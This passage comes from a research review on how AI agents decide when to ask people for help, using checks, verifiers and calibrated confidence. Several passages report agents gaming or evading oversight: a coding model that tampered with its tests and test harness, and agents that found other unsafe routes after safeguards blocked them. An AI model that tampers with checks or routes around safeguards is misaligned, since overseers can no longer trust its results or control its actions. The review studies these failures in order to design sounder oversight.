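A separate test on the customer task is more relevant to asking for help. It included an agent that verified the state after an unclear response but never retried, and reported failure if it couldn't confirm the action. This agent succeeded in about 80% of runs, compared with 72% for the agent that verified and retried, and 58% for the blind one. The gap between the two verifying agents may be noise, but stopping after a failed check did at least as well as retrying. However, nobody received the failure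 reports, and Mansoor and colleagues mention human intervention only as future work.

### Checks before the action

Checks on a proposed action can stop a mistake before it takes effect, and they often take very little compute. Althoubi built one for shell commands, the text instructions that agents use to operate a computer. It checks whether the command is well formed, the program exists and the program accepts the given options. On 9,930 commands for 482 programs, it caught 95.8% of the invalid ones and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones.

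All of the false alarms came from the check on options, because the verifier had to extract the permitted options from each program's help text and sometimes missed one. The other two checks, which are exact, caught half of the invalid commands on their own. When the verifier skipped the most ambiguous options, the false alarm rate fell to 7.0% and it caught just as many errors. Althoubi proposes blocking a command only when it fails one of the exact checks, and warning the agent when an option looks wrong.

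Four-fifths of the commands in this test were invalid, which makes warnings look more reliable than they would be in normal use. If 5% of an agent's commands were invalid, 1,000 commands would produce about 48 correct warnings and 67 false ones. Sending every warning to a person would waste a lot of time, especially since the agent can usually correct an option itself.

Althoubi also tested edits to code files. After a file had shifted by one line, edits that specified line numbers changed the wrong lines in 99.1% of cases, with no error reported. A safer tool searched for the surrounding text and rejected the edit if the match was ambiguous. It made one unnoticed wrong edit in 8,320 trials, but completed only 51% of single edits to changed files, versus 98% for a more permissive matching method.

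*StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) checks a coding agent's proposed actions against the actual project. If the agent proposes running a script, StateMirror extracts the conditions the script depends on, such as whether a file or software package exists, and looks them up without running anything. The median check takes 1.5 milliseconds. On 2,508 actions from failed runs, it found 72.2% of the actions that relied on something that didn't exist. It wrongly flagged 64 of the 1,107 other actions, or 5.8%.

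Those 1,107 cases were difficult because the researchers had picked them by searching for signs of failure. In live use on 385 programming tasks, StateMirror gave 50 warnings over 3,829 actions, and 46 of the flagged actions did fail when they ran. When the researchers reran the affected tasks and blocked the faulty actions, the agent's first replacement worked in 45 of 46 cases, so the agent should repair these failures itself. In another test on 79 tasks, blocking reduced the time spent by 15.8%, but the agent solved 48 tasks with or without it.

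When StateMirror can't determine whether a condition holds, it lets the action through. That makes sense for a missing software package, where the agent typically loses three steps before it recovers, but it would be a bad rule for a refund whose eligibility check has timed out. Under the cost rule, an Unknown result can justify going ahead when an error would do little harm and asking for help when it would do a lot.

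Neither study tests escalation to a person. Althoubi's checks reject an action or warn the agent, and StateMirror prompts the agent for a new action.

### Which results should go to a person

For the refund agent, the evidence supports the following division of work.

| Result | What the agent can do | When to hand over |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong order number or badly formed call | Correct it and check again | The same check keeps failing |
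| Customer not eligible, or amount above the limit | Lower the amount if it was a slip | At once, if the request itself breaks the rule |
| Service refuses for now | Wait and retry | The refusals outlast the retry limit |
| False after the payment call | Resend with the same key | Still False after the last retry |
| Unknown | Wait and read again | Still Unknown at the deadline |
| Response contradicts the state, or there are two refunds | Make no more payments | At once |

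A response contradicts the state when, for example, the agent receives a success message for a refund that is still missing after the full waiting period. The agent can't explain the contradiction by repeating the call, but someone who can inspect the payment service's logs might be able to.

Some systems do escalate, but their trigger is not a failed postcondition. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) describes software that counts failed tool calls and moves to an escalation phase after two or three, depending on the tool. The software checks this count before any other rule, so no other rule can override the escalation. A count is simple to implement, but it doesn't distinguish a lost request from a lost reply.

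Li's simulation comes closer. Agents could contact a simulated operator, who looked up what had really happened and answered after 15 minutes of simulated time. On a service with no way to read back an action, the stronger models escalated in 87% of the runs in which the action might already have taken effect, and made duplicates in 13%. Where they could read the state, they usually relied on that instead, and made duplicates in about 30%. An incomplete check thus led to more duplicates than no check, because the models used it in place of asking the operator.

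A safety layer can have the same effect. Li added one that verified the state before repeated actions, blocked repeats it couldn't verify and told the agent to escalate them. When requests were still in progress, GPT-6 Sol's escalation rate fell from 12% to 3% and its duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71%. The model had been told that the layer would verify retries, so it relied on the layer to do so. Because the layer couldn't detect the unfinished requests either, its verifier should have returned Unknown.

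If a check blocks an action without handing the case over, the agent may find another unsafe route. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which agents did this. Software blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. This is a single study, but it suggests that a harness should count several blocked attempts at the same goal as one repeated failure and request help.

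*Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested handovers directly, using coding tasks with deliberately broken environments. The researchers defined in advance what evidence would justify giving up. For example, an agent could give up over a missing software package only after an attempt to install or download it had also failed. Temporary faults cleared after one or two failures, so an agent that escalated at the first error was wrong on those tasks. If only the tests were unavailable, the agent was supposed to save its work and report it as unverified.

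Giving agents a tool for escalating to a human reduced the share of runs that used up all 80 steps from 34.0% to 6.7%, though a few handovers were premature. The tool ended the run and filed a ticket, so no person took part. Almost all tickets named the obstacle and the help required, but 35.7% only partly described what the agent had already done and verified. If the task is a refund, a colleague who reads "payment timed out" and doesn't know about the first attempt may well send the money again, which is the error the handover was meant to prevent.

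## Which tasks offer checks?

The refund agent can hand over a case on a failed check because the shop has a payments table that software can read in a moment. An agent that drafts a complaint letter or haggles over a price has nothing like that table. Five properties determine how useful a check is as a trigger for asking:

1. The result is observable, meaning that software can read what the action changed.
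2. The check arrives before the harm, or while someone can still undo it.
3. The check is cheap compared with the loss it prevents.
4. It covers most of the ways in which the task can fail.
5. The agent can't influence the result except by doing the task properly.

### Timing, cost, coverage and influence

A late check is often still useful because agents can undo most of what they do. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, only 0.8% of 998,481 tool calls appeared irreversible. However, Claude made those classifications, and the figure doesn't measure how large the losses from those calls could be. In the refund case, the payment is one of perhaps a dozen calls, but it carries most of the risk.

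*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats a task as safe to automate only if a person can verify the result for less than the task's value budget. The cost rule usually sets a lower maximum on spending for a check. In the example with 100 refunds, the signal was worth at most 0.48 per refund, however valuable the refunds were.

It is easy to overestimate how many kinds of defect a check covers. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026) describes an experiment with six files of evidence from successful work on computer networks. The researchers made four faulty versions of each file, including one in which a later observation contradicted an earlier one. All 24 faulty files passed the existing automatic check because none of its rules covered these defects. Two language models also reviewed the files and accepted all 24. A checker with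 rules for the four defects rejected every faulty file and accepted the clean ones. The researchers knew which rules to write because they had planted the defects, whereas a developer has to anticipate them.

An agent may also be able to change the check. If it can edit the payments table directly, it can create the row that the verifier looks for. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team automatically reviewed a coding model's runs and found tampering with the tests in 3.7% of them and with the software that ran the tests in 8.3%. Those runs passed less often than average (47% and 41%, compared with 60%), so tampering wasn't an effective shortcut there. In another 4.3% of runs, the model retrieved material containing the solution, and 72% of those runs passed. Keeping the tests where the agent can't edit them prevents tampering, but a copied solution will still pass.

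The Qwen Team doubts that any current verifier for code is all three of thorough, hard to manipulate and easy to run at scale. In its comparison, tests are easy to run at scale and fairly hard to manipulate, but they cover "only a thin layer of intent". Model judges cover more, but a capable agent can exploit them. Expert review is thorough and hard to manipulate, but too slow to use at scale.

### How task types compare

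The ratings below are rough judgments about a typical setup, not measurements.

| Task | Typical check | Observable? | In time? | Cheap? | Coverage | Free of the agent's influence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Proof checker | Yes | Yes | Yes | High | Yes |
| Calculation | Repeat by another method | Yes | Yes | Yes | High | Yes |
| Software | Tests, type checker | Yes | Yes, before release | Usually | Medium | If the tests are protected |
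| Database and account changes | Query the record | Yes | Often too late | Yes | Medium | If it can't edit records directly |
| File operations | Compare with a backup | Yes | Yes, with a backup | Yes | Medium | If the backup is protected |
| Graphical interfaces | Read the screen or the record behind it | Partly | Often too late | Varies | Low to medium | Mostly |
| Web research | Open the cited pages | Partly | Yes | Varies | Low | Partly |
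| Data analysis | Rerun the code, reproduce the result | Partly | Yes | Rarely | Low to medium | Partly |
| Writing and advice | Check the format and cited facts | Partly | Partly | Partly | Low | Partly |
| Negotiation | Compare the terms with set limits | Partly | Yes, before signing | Yes | Low | Partly |

A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, so it catches nearly all errors in a proof of the theorem as written. But it doesn't check whether the formal theorem is the one the mathematician meant. If the agent also translated the theorem into formal language, it may have proved something else.

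Tasks often lack a check that is both early enough to prevent a mistake and thorough enough to catch it. An account change is easy to verify, but only after it has happened. A research report can be inspected before anyone acts on it, but there is little to compare it with. Opening the cited pages will show whether they support the claims, but not whether the agent missed a better source.

The visible result in a graphical interface can be misleading. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) warns that an agent may produce the expected page while changing the wrong account. A screenshot would then seem to confirm that the task succeeded. Querying the underlying record could reveal the mistake, but people often give an agent a graphical interface because the system doesn't allow such queries.

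In a negotiation, software can check that the agreed price is below the buyer's limit, but not whether the seller would have accepted less, because the buyer's agent has no record of the seller's lowest price.

### Execution, correctness and intent

A check can test whether the action happened (*execution*), whether the result is right (*correctness*), or whether it was the right thing to do (*intent*). For the refund, a query that finds one new row checks execution, and comparing the amount with the kettle's price checks correctness. Neither checks intent, because whether the shop owed the refund depends on whether the kettle arrived broken and what the shop's policy allows.

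Checks become scarcer in that order because each needs more information than the last. To check execution, software only has to read the state. To check correctness, it also needs an expected value, which often comes from the agent. If the agent has wrongly picked the kettle that cost 60, it will set the postcondition to 60, and the wrong refund will pass. To check intent, the software would need a record of what the people involved want or owe each other, and often no such record exists.

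In software development, too, passing tests can show that the code gives the expected output, but not that the user wanted this feature or wanted it to work this way. *The Verification Horizon* points out that people often can't state all their expectations until they see a result that violates one. For web pages, where appearance matters, the Qwen Team used a model that operates the page in a live browser and grades its function, layout and look. This covers more of what the user wants than a fixed test does, but it again relies on a model's assessment.

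An organisation can turn some questions of intent into questions of correctness by writing rules. If the shop's policy is to refund any item reported within 30 days with a photo of the damage, software can check the date and whether a photo exists. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) extends this idea to whole tasks. It proposes to keep splitting a task until a test, a formal proof or some other method can verify each part, as *DelegateEval* (2026) explains.

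Splitting works less well when the difficulty lies in how the parts fit together. *Research with AI Agents* (2026) compares a database query to a laboratory instrument, which a lab validates against reference standards and doesn't re-check at every use. But the agent chooses different queries to run and combine each time, and no automatic criterion can classify that choice as right or wrong. Rules have limits too, since a customer can meet the photo rule with a picture of somebody else's kettle. *Intelligent AI Delegation* acknowledges that people may disagree about subjective tasks even with a precise rubric, and that errors may surface long after a task is marked complete.

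When the rules don't settle what the user wants, the most direct check is to ask the user. That check is itself a request for help, so the agent can't use an external check to decide when to ask.

### The test-oracle problem

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) describes a software test as having an input, a program, an output and an *oracle*, which determines whether the output is correct. Its example is a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. For the input 1900, the right answer is "no", because years divisible by 100 are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. That oracle is easy to write because the rule is known. For most real programs, nobody knows the right outputs in advance, and working them out by hand takes a lot of work. Testers call this long-standing difficulty the *oracle problem*.

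*Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations* (2022) gives compilers, simulators and search engines as examples. *Testing Medical Rules Web Services in Practice* (2024) describes researchers who could generate inputs that produced different results from a medical rule, but couldn't say which of only four results was correct for a given input: pass, fail, warning or outside the rule.

Testers therefore often check something weaker than the full answer. Mughal and Bilal list three common methods:

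- An *assertion* states a condition on the output, for example that any year reported as a leap year is divisible by 4.
- A *metamorphic relation* compares related runs, for example by requiring the same answer when the function receives the same year twice.
- *Differential testing* runs two programs that should agree and treats a difference as a possible bug.

Suppose a function treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year. It gives three wrong answers in every 400 years, and neither the assertion nor the repeated run will catch any of them. Differential testing will, unless the second program has the same bug. As with invariants, a pass from any of these methods is weaker evidence than a fail.

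The source of the expected answer also matters. An oracle based on the existing code accepts whatever the code does now, so it can catch later changes but not existing bugs. A coding agent that derives tests from its own patch has the same problem. Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 studies in which language models wrote or served as oracles, and just over half of the oracles used no specification. Such oracles can be used on undocumented code, but they leave a developer with little to cite when someone disputes a result.

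### How much agent work can be checked?

In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) counted how many operations allow an *exact check*, a condition that must hold whenever the service has applied the request correctly. In a shop's database, for example, the number of orders marked as damaged plus the number not marked as damaged must equal the total number of orders. If they differ, the service has ignored or misread part of a query.

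Of 84 documented operations in 13 public research interfaces, 61 (73%) allowed an exact check. These included all 43 search and list operations but only 18 of the other 41. Five of the 16 lookups by ID allowed one. Dip and colleagues counted none of the five operations that write data as allowing a check, but they left out the option of reading the record back, which would add at most five to the total.

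The researchers classified the operations using the documentation of well-documented services, and they expect a lower share for undocumented or free-text tools. The count also doesn't measure correctness or intent. If the agent searches for damaged toasters when it should have searched for damaged kettles, the service can answer the query correctly and every check will pass.

For a broader estimate, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, had a language model rate tasks from O\*NET, a database of US occupational tasks, on how suitable they are for training AI. Among 10,045 tasks that can be done digitally, the average score for verification was 5.2, where 1 means rare experts disagree about the result and 10 means a program can check it completely. A quarter of the tasks scored 3 or lower, and a quarter 7 or higher. The same tasks averaged 6.6 on whether they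 produce something concrete to inspect, so having a finished document or file doesn't guarantee a reliable way to judge it.

These scores probably overstate how many tasks offer an external check during a run, because the rubric gave credit for grading by other models and for methods that might become available within five years. *The Delegation Divide* (2026), which also relies on ratings by models, found that agents could do substantial parts of many occupational tasks but finish very few without a human step. Clerical work had the largest share of tasks that agents could finish, partly because someone else accepts the result.

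Current use of agents leans towards software, where checks are relatively common. In Anthropic's study, nearly half of the tool calls on its public interface were for software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. The count of calls overstates software's share of deployments, because coding agents make many calls per task. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that software production is also the most common use of OpenAI's Codex, as expected for a coding agent.

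However, much of this work doesn't produce anything a test can check. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real conversations with coding agents, 18.2% of prompts asked the agent to explain existing code or behaviour, 12.1% asked for new code and 12.1% asked for debugging. A test can check a new function or a bug fix, but not whether an explanation is accurate and answers the question. Nobody seems to have directly measured what share of real agent work has a usable check.

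Benchmarks make checks look more available than they are. *DelegateEval* reports that AppWorld, for example, inspects the state of its applications to see whether the agent completed the task and whether it changed anything it shouldn't have. A benchmark can do this because its designers decided in advance what the final state should be. A shop that uses an agent to work out a refund doesn't already have the correct amount to check against.

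Designers also choose tasks they can grade. *VADE* (2026) notes that when designers can't verify a task by running something, they often narrow it to a multiple-choice question or a single value. Picking the right figure from four options is much easier than deciding which figure a report needs, so an agent's score on such tasks, and any trigger for asking for help that was tuned on them, may not carry over to the report.

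## Which trigger makes better decisions?

Many tasks offer some kind of check, but the check isn't necessarily a better trigger than the agent's own confidence. In an invented example, an agent completes 100 runs, 70 right and 30 wrong. As before, a wrong action carries a penalty of 10, a question carries a penalty of 2, and the person who answers always resolves the case.

| Rule for asking | Failures flagged | Successes flagged | Cost of questions | Cost of missed failures | Total |
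|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 × 10 = 300 | 300 |
| Always ask | 30 | 70 | 100 × 2 = 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Weak confidence signal | 12 | 21 | 33 × 2 = 66 | 18 × 10 = 180 | 246 |
| Good check | 24 | 7 | 31 × 2 = 62 | 6 × 10 = 60 | 122 |
| Narrow check | 6 | 0 | 6 × 2 = 12 | 24 × 10 = 240 | 252 |

Each failure that a signal flags saves 8, and each false alarm wastes 2, so

$$\text{total cost} = 300 - 8 \times \text{failures flagged} + 2 \times \text{successes flagged}.$$

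The good check costs least because it flags 24 of the 30 failures. The narrow check raises no false alarms, but it misses so many failures that it costs slightly more than the weak confidence signal. The calculation is the same whether a signal comes from inside or outside the model.

An agent's confidence can be as poor as the weak signal or as good as the good check. The weak signal's AUROC of 0.55 is similar to that of the patch reviews in Kaddour's study, and the good check's 0.85 equals the web search agents' average at the last step. The narrow check has a higher AUROC (0.60) than the weak signal but costs more, so AUROC alone isn't enough to choose a trigger.

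The ranking also depends on the cost of a wrong action. If that cost were 5 instead of 10, the total cost would be 150 for never asking, 156 for the weak confidence signal, 132 for the narrow check and 92 for the good check. False alarms would then matter more relative to wrong actions, so the narrow check would beat the weak confidence signal, which would become worse than never asking.

With the original costs, asking about every run is better than relying on either poor signal. The chance of success is 73% (49 in 67) for runs the weak confidence signal doesn't flag and 74% (70 in 94) for runs the narrow check doesn't flag. Both are below the cost rule's 80% threshold, so the agent should ask about those runs too. A run that passes the good check has a 91% chance of success, so the agent can act on it without asking.

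### What a query's result adds to confidence

*I Need Help! Evaluating LLM's Ability to Ask for Users' Support* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2024) compares the two triggers directly, though the models it tested are now old. Each model had to turn a question into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. It could ask for a hint written by a person, such as how to calculate a financial indicator from the stored values.

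The researchers gave the model one of three sets of information and asked whether it needed a hint. The first set contained only the question and the structure of the database. The second added the query the model had written, and the third also added what the database returned when the query ran. They used the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" as the model's estimate of how much it needed help.

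To score each version, Wu and colleagues varied how often the model asked for hints, from never to always, and plotted the resulting gain in accuracy. The score is the area under that curve, scaled so that asking at random gives 0.5.

| Model | Question only | With its own query | With the query's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.576 | 0.581 | 0.664 |
| GPT-4o | 0.548 | 0.574 | 0.599 |
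| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.530 | 0.568 | 0.624 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.439 | 0.474 | 0.631 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 0.498 | 0.486 | 0.585 |
| WizardCoder 34B | 0.492 | 0.476 | 0.510 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.483 | 0.450 | 0.499 |

The scale depends on how much the hints help each model, so scores can only be compared within a row. All seven models did best when they saw the query's result. GPT-4 Turbo gained almost nothing from seeing its own query again, but gained 0.083 from seeing the result. Without the result, the last four models in the table scored at or below chance, and Llama 3 remained at or below chance even after seeing it.

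This is good evidence that external feedback helps an agent decide when to ask. But the best method uses the database's result as evidence and the model's confidence to decide whether to ask. The evidence therefore doesn't show that a check should replace confidence. Wu and colleagues didn't test the database's result on its own, for example by having the agent ask whenever a query fails or returns an empty table.

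The way the researchers obtained the confidence also made a large difference for GPT-4 Turbo. Its score fell from 0.664 to 0.485 when it had to write down a probability, although it saw the same query result. The stated probability didn't reflect the useful evidence in that result, so it was useless as a trigger. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score fell only from 0.631 to 0.595, and Mixtral's hardly changed.

The hints also fell well short of the perfect answers in the invented example. Even with a hint for every question, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy rose only from 31% to 49%. The score therefore reflects both how well a model recognises its failures and how well it uses help. GPT-3.5 Turbo recognised its failures better than chance after seeing its own query, but its score stayed near chance because the hints repaired too few of the queries it asked about.

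There seems to be no similar comparison on current models. Newer models may recognise more of their errors from the query alone, which would reduce the benefit of running it, or they may make better use of the result.

### Search results, code execution and confidence

One test of whether feedback from tools improves an agent's confidence is whether the agent becomes less sure of its wrong answers. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, found that this depends on the tool. They tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model, without tools, with a prompt to use a tool, and after training to use it. The tool was search for factual questions and Python for mathematics problems. The table shows the model's average confidence on questions that it got wrong in all three setups.

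| Questions | Tool | No tool | Prompted to use it | Trained to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (facts) | Search | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| HotpotQA (facts) | Search | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | Code | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Code | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | Code | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the feedback each tool gives. Faulty code often produces an error message, whereas a search nearly always returns something, whether or not it answers the question. The agent may then treat its answer as supported because it ran a search, or because it found a passage that shares words with the question.

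This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the subject, because the model used search only for facts and code only for mathematics. The two trained agents also differed in training method. Prompting the model to write code reduced its accuracy on MATH-500 from 63% to 49%, so some of the fall in confidence may reflect trouble with the tool rather than useful feedback about the answer.

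Even if code execution caused the fall, the model remained far too confident. Its confidence on wrong answers still averaged 0.87 to 0.89, about the same as on wrong factual answers without any tool. If the agent asked for help only when its confidence was below 0.8, it still wouldn't ask about a typical wrong answer.

Lower confidence on wrong answers also doesn't show that an agent is better at ranking right answers above wrong ones, because its confidence on right answers may have fallen too. After training, the code agent had an AUROC of 0.49 on AIME 2024 and 0.62 on MATH-500, compared with 0.60 for the search agent on both sets of facts. Code execution therefore gave this model no clear advantage over search in telling its right answers from its wrong ones. One reason may be that a program can run without an error and still give a wrong answer.

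Larger models may behave differently. The web search agents whose final confidence separated successes from failures well used much larger models than this one. Their results show that search doesn't always prevent an agent from recognising its failures.

### Training an agent to report better confidence

Xuan and colleagues then trained search agents with rewards for accurate confidence as well as right answers. Let $y$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $q$ be the confidence the agent states. One reward, which they took from earlier work, is

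$$R = y - \lambda (q - y)^2.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, a right answer with zero confidence earns 0, and so does a wrong answer with zero confidence. Xuan and colleagues think this overlap allows the agent to settle for wrong answers as long as it admits that they are probably wrong. Their own reward keeps the two cases apart:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + \beta_1\,\big(1 - (1-q)^2\big) & \text{if the answer is right,} \\ -\beta_2\, q^2 & \text{if it is wrong.} \end{cases}$$

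Here $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are positive numbers that set how heavily confidence is weighted. A right answer earns at least 1, and a wrong answer earns at most 0.

On Natural Questions, the 3-billion-parameter agent with ordinary training answered 43.1% correctly, with a calibration error of 0.53 and an AUROC of 0.60. The overlapping reward lowered the calibration error to 0.09 and raised the AUROC to 0.94, but accuracy fell to 22.3%. With the separated reward, accuracy was 45.5%, the calibration error was 0.30 and the AUROC was 0.70.

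The version with 22.3% accuracy may not be the worst if the agent can ask a person. With the costs from the invented example, an agent that is right 43% of the time and ranks its answers poorly should ask about nearly everything, at a cost of about 200 per 100 questions. An agent that gave only 22 right answers but could identify exactly which ones were right would ask about the other 78, at a cost of 156. The real agent's ranking wasn't perfect, so the saving would be smaller, and a developer who looked only at accuracy would miss it.

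The training didn't work equally well in every setting. When a live web search service replaced the stored copy of Wikipedia, the separated reward raised the 3-billion-parameter agent's AUROC from 0.66 to 0.82 but lowered Qwen3-4B's from 0.825 to 0.765. For the agent that ran code, the reward raised AUROC on AIME 2024 only from 0.49 to 0.55. The largest model in these experiments had 7 billion parameters, and all the questions had short answers that a program could mark.

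### When should the agent pay for a check?

An agent can run a check every time if it takes few resources, but some checks take many. According to *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), running a patch can require a separate environment for each task. Judging the patch without running it takes fewer resources, but is less reliable and may depend on style. An agent's confidence can help it decide when to use the more reliable check.

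Suppose the good check from the invented example costs 0.5 per use. It flags 80% of failures and 10% of successes, and the agent asks if the check flags a run and acts if it passes. If $p$ is the chance of success before the check, the expected cost is

$$0.5 + 2\,[\,0.8(1-p) + 0.1p\,] + 10 \times 0.2(1-p) = 4.1 - 3.4p.$$

The first term is the loss from running the check, the second is the loss from asking questions, and the third is the loss from failures the check misses. The agent can compare the total with the expected loss from acting at once, $10(1-p)$, and the loss from asking at once, 2.

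| Chance of success | Act at once | Ask at once | Check first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.00 | 2.00 | 2.40 | Ask |
| 0.70 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 1.72 | Check |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.87 | Act |

Checking first has the lowest expected loss when $p$ is between about 0.62 and 0.89. An agent with very low confidence should skip the check and ask for help, because even a pass would often be misleading. The check is most useful near the threshold of 0.8, where its result is most likely to change the decision.

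The result then updates the estimate. If $p$ is 0.7, a pass raises it to

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.9}{0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.2} \approx 0.91,$$

and a flag lowers it to about 0.23. These figures assume that the check is equally accurate at every level of confidence. If it tends to miss the same errors as the model, a pass should raise the estimate by less.

A confidence signal that barely separates runs likely to succeed from runs likely to fail can't reduce the number of checks. In the invented example, the weak signal divides the runs into one group with a 64% chance of success and another with a 73% chance. Checking is the best choice for both groups, so the agent should check every run, as it would without the signal.

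*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) tested whether a small model, Qwen3-8B, could make such trade-offs. In one game, a prize was hidden in one of three boxes, and the model could guess immediately or accept a penalty to look inside a box first. It followed the best strategy in 94% of games when it was given the probability for each box, but in only 23% when it wasn't, which suggests that it could do the reasoning but needed usable estimates.

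The researchers then gave the model trivia questions that it could answer from memory or look up. A lookup multiplied the reward for a right answer by a factor $\gamma$ between 0.1 and 0.65. The model should therefore look something up when

$$\gamma \, p_{\text{lookup}} \geq p_{\text{memory}},$$

where the two probabilities are its chances of being right with and without the lookup. On average, it was right 58% of the time with a lookup and 23% without. At $\gamma = 0.5$, it should look up any answer that it has less than a 29% chance of knowing.

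The model's stated confidence was far too high, and recalibration cut its error from 0.618 to 0.029. When the model chose whether to look something up, its average reward was 0.283 without the corrected estimates and 0.293 with them. The reward was 0.226 when it never looked anything up and 0.213 when it always did. Most of the gain came from letting the model choose, and the corrected estimates added only a little.

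In a second task, the agent had to read a data file whose format it didn't know. It could test parts of the format first or run its code and see what happened. Without estimates of the likely format, it always tested first, even when running the code carried the smaller penalty. Training on the task's rewards didn't change this. When a small separate model supplied estimates based on the file's name, the agent varied its choice with the penalties, and its reward after training was 0.268, compared with 0.259 without the estimates.

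*SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) describes a similar decision for coding agents. At each step, a model rates how uncertain the agent is, how important the step is and how likely the step is to be wrong, wasteful or harmful. A high rating on any of the three can justify running the verifier. The second and third ratings allow the harness to check a confident agent's first edit or its claim to have finished. A rule based only on uncertainty would skip those checks, even if the agent was wrong.

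### Using confidence and a check together

Using two signals is better than using one only if they catch different failures. Suppose the agent in the invented example asks whenever either the weak confidence signal or the narrow check flags a run. If the narrow check's six failures are all among the 12 that the confidence signal flags, the total stays at 246. If none of the six overlap, the agent catches 18 failures and the total falls to 198, slightly less than the total for asking every time.

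*CalVerT* (Vinod, Ding and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) measured the effect of two signals on agents that answer questions from retrieved documents. The first is a confidence score that combines the model's own judgment of its answer with agreement between samples. The second is a *grounding* score from a separate model, which splits the answer into claims and rates how well the documents support each one. The agent sees both scores and, with no fixed threshold, chooses whether to accept its answer, retrieve more documents, rewrite the answer or split up the question.

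The table shows results for Qwen3-32B on 300 questions from 2WikiMultihopQA, which require facts from several articles. F1 here measures how much the agent's wording overlaps with the correct answer.

| Scores shown to the agent | F1 | Average number of turns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0 | 7.4 |
| Confidence only | 39.2 | 8.4 |
| Grounding only | 60.4 | 6.0 |
| Both | 69.7 | 5.5 |

The agent did worse with either score alone and better with both. With only the confidence score, it kept rewriting its answer and splitting up the question until it ran out of turns.

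The test's design may explain much of that collapse. The confidence score came from the model's answer before retrieval and was never updated, so an agent could retrieve perfect evidence and still see the same low score. If so, the result is evidence against relying on outdated confidence scores, not against confidence scores in general. In a separate test, Vinod and colleagues used the confidence score alone to decide when to retrieve documents in five existing systems. F1 improved by 1.4 to 15.4 points in four of them and fell by 1 point in the fifth, though each result is based on only 100 questions.

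The benefit of showing both scores varied as well. Vinod and colleagues tested two models on four sets of questions. Two of the eight comparisons showed a statistically significant gain in F1, one showed a significant loss, and five were inconclusive. On 2WikiMultihopQA, Qwen3-32B took fewer turns with the scores, but calculating them increased its total computation by 159%. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, did worse when it saw the scores and improved only after training with them.

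The grounding score is also a weak external check, because another model produces it. It tests whether the documents support the answer, so an answer that repeats a document's mistake will pass. When the agent didn't accept its answer, it kept working, which is less of a burden than interrupting a person.

In coding, external checks and the model's confidence can be combined more closely, because running the model's programs shows whether they agree. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation*, have a model write several programs for a task, along with inputs to test them on. Software runs the programs and groups those that give the same outputs. If no group is large enough, the model declines the task. Two programs can therefore count as agreeing even if their text differs, which solves the problem with comparing code as text.

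The model may also write invalid test inputs. If the task is to compute the $n$th Fibonacci number, one correct program may return an error for $n = -1$, another may return zero, and a third may loop forever. Their results would differ, so the model would decline a task it can do. The software therefore discards inputs that make many programs crash or produce widely different outputs.

A set of tasks with reliable tests determines how much agreement to require. Zhou and colleagues measure the risk on a task as the chance that $k$ randomly chosen programs are all wrong. If $c$ of $n$ programs are right, the estimate is

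$$\binom{n-c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

If 4 of 10 programs are right, two chosen at random are both wrong one time in three. The method sets its cutoff to keep the average risk from accepted tasks below a limit, with a chosen level of confidence. That guarantee holds only if new tasks resemble the earlier ones. It also doesn't prevent all the programs from misreading the task in the same way, and the test inputs come without independent correct outputs that could reveal the mistake.

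On short programming problems, the share of refusals that were justified was on average 26.5 percentage points higher than with the best competing method. Zhou and colleagues chose this measure over the share of failures caught because a model can catch nearly every failure by refusing most tasks. But a high share of justified refusals can still come with a high cost. In the invented example, every question from the narrow check is justified, yet that check has the highest cost of the three signals.

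## Do agents notice when a tool fails?

An agent has to recognise that a tool call has failed before it can retry or ask for help, unless the harness handles the failure. This is easy when the tool returns an error message. It is harder after a *silent failure*, a tool call that looks successful but did not do or return what the agent asked. Suppose the order lookup reports that the broken kettle cost 58, when the customer paid 85. The number is plausible and comes with a success code, so the agent may well refund 58.

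### Error messages and plausible wrong values

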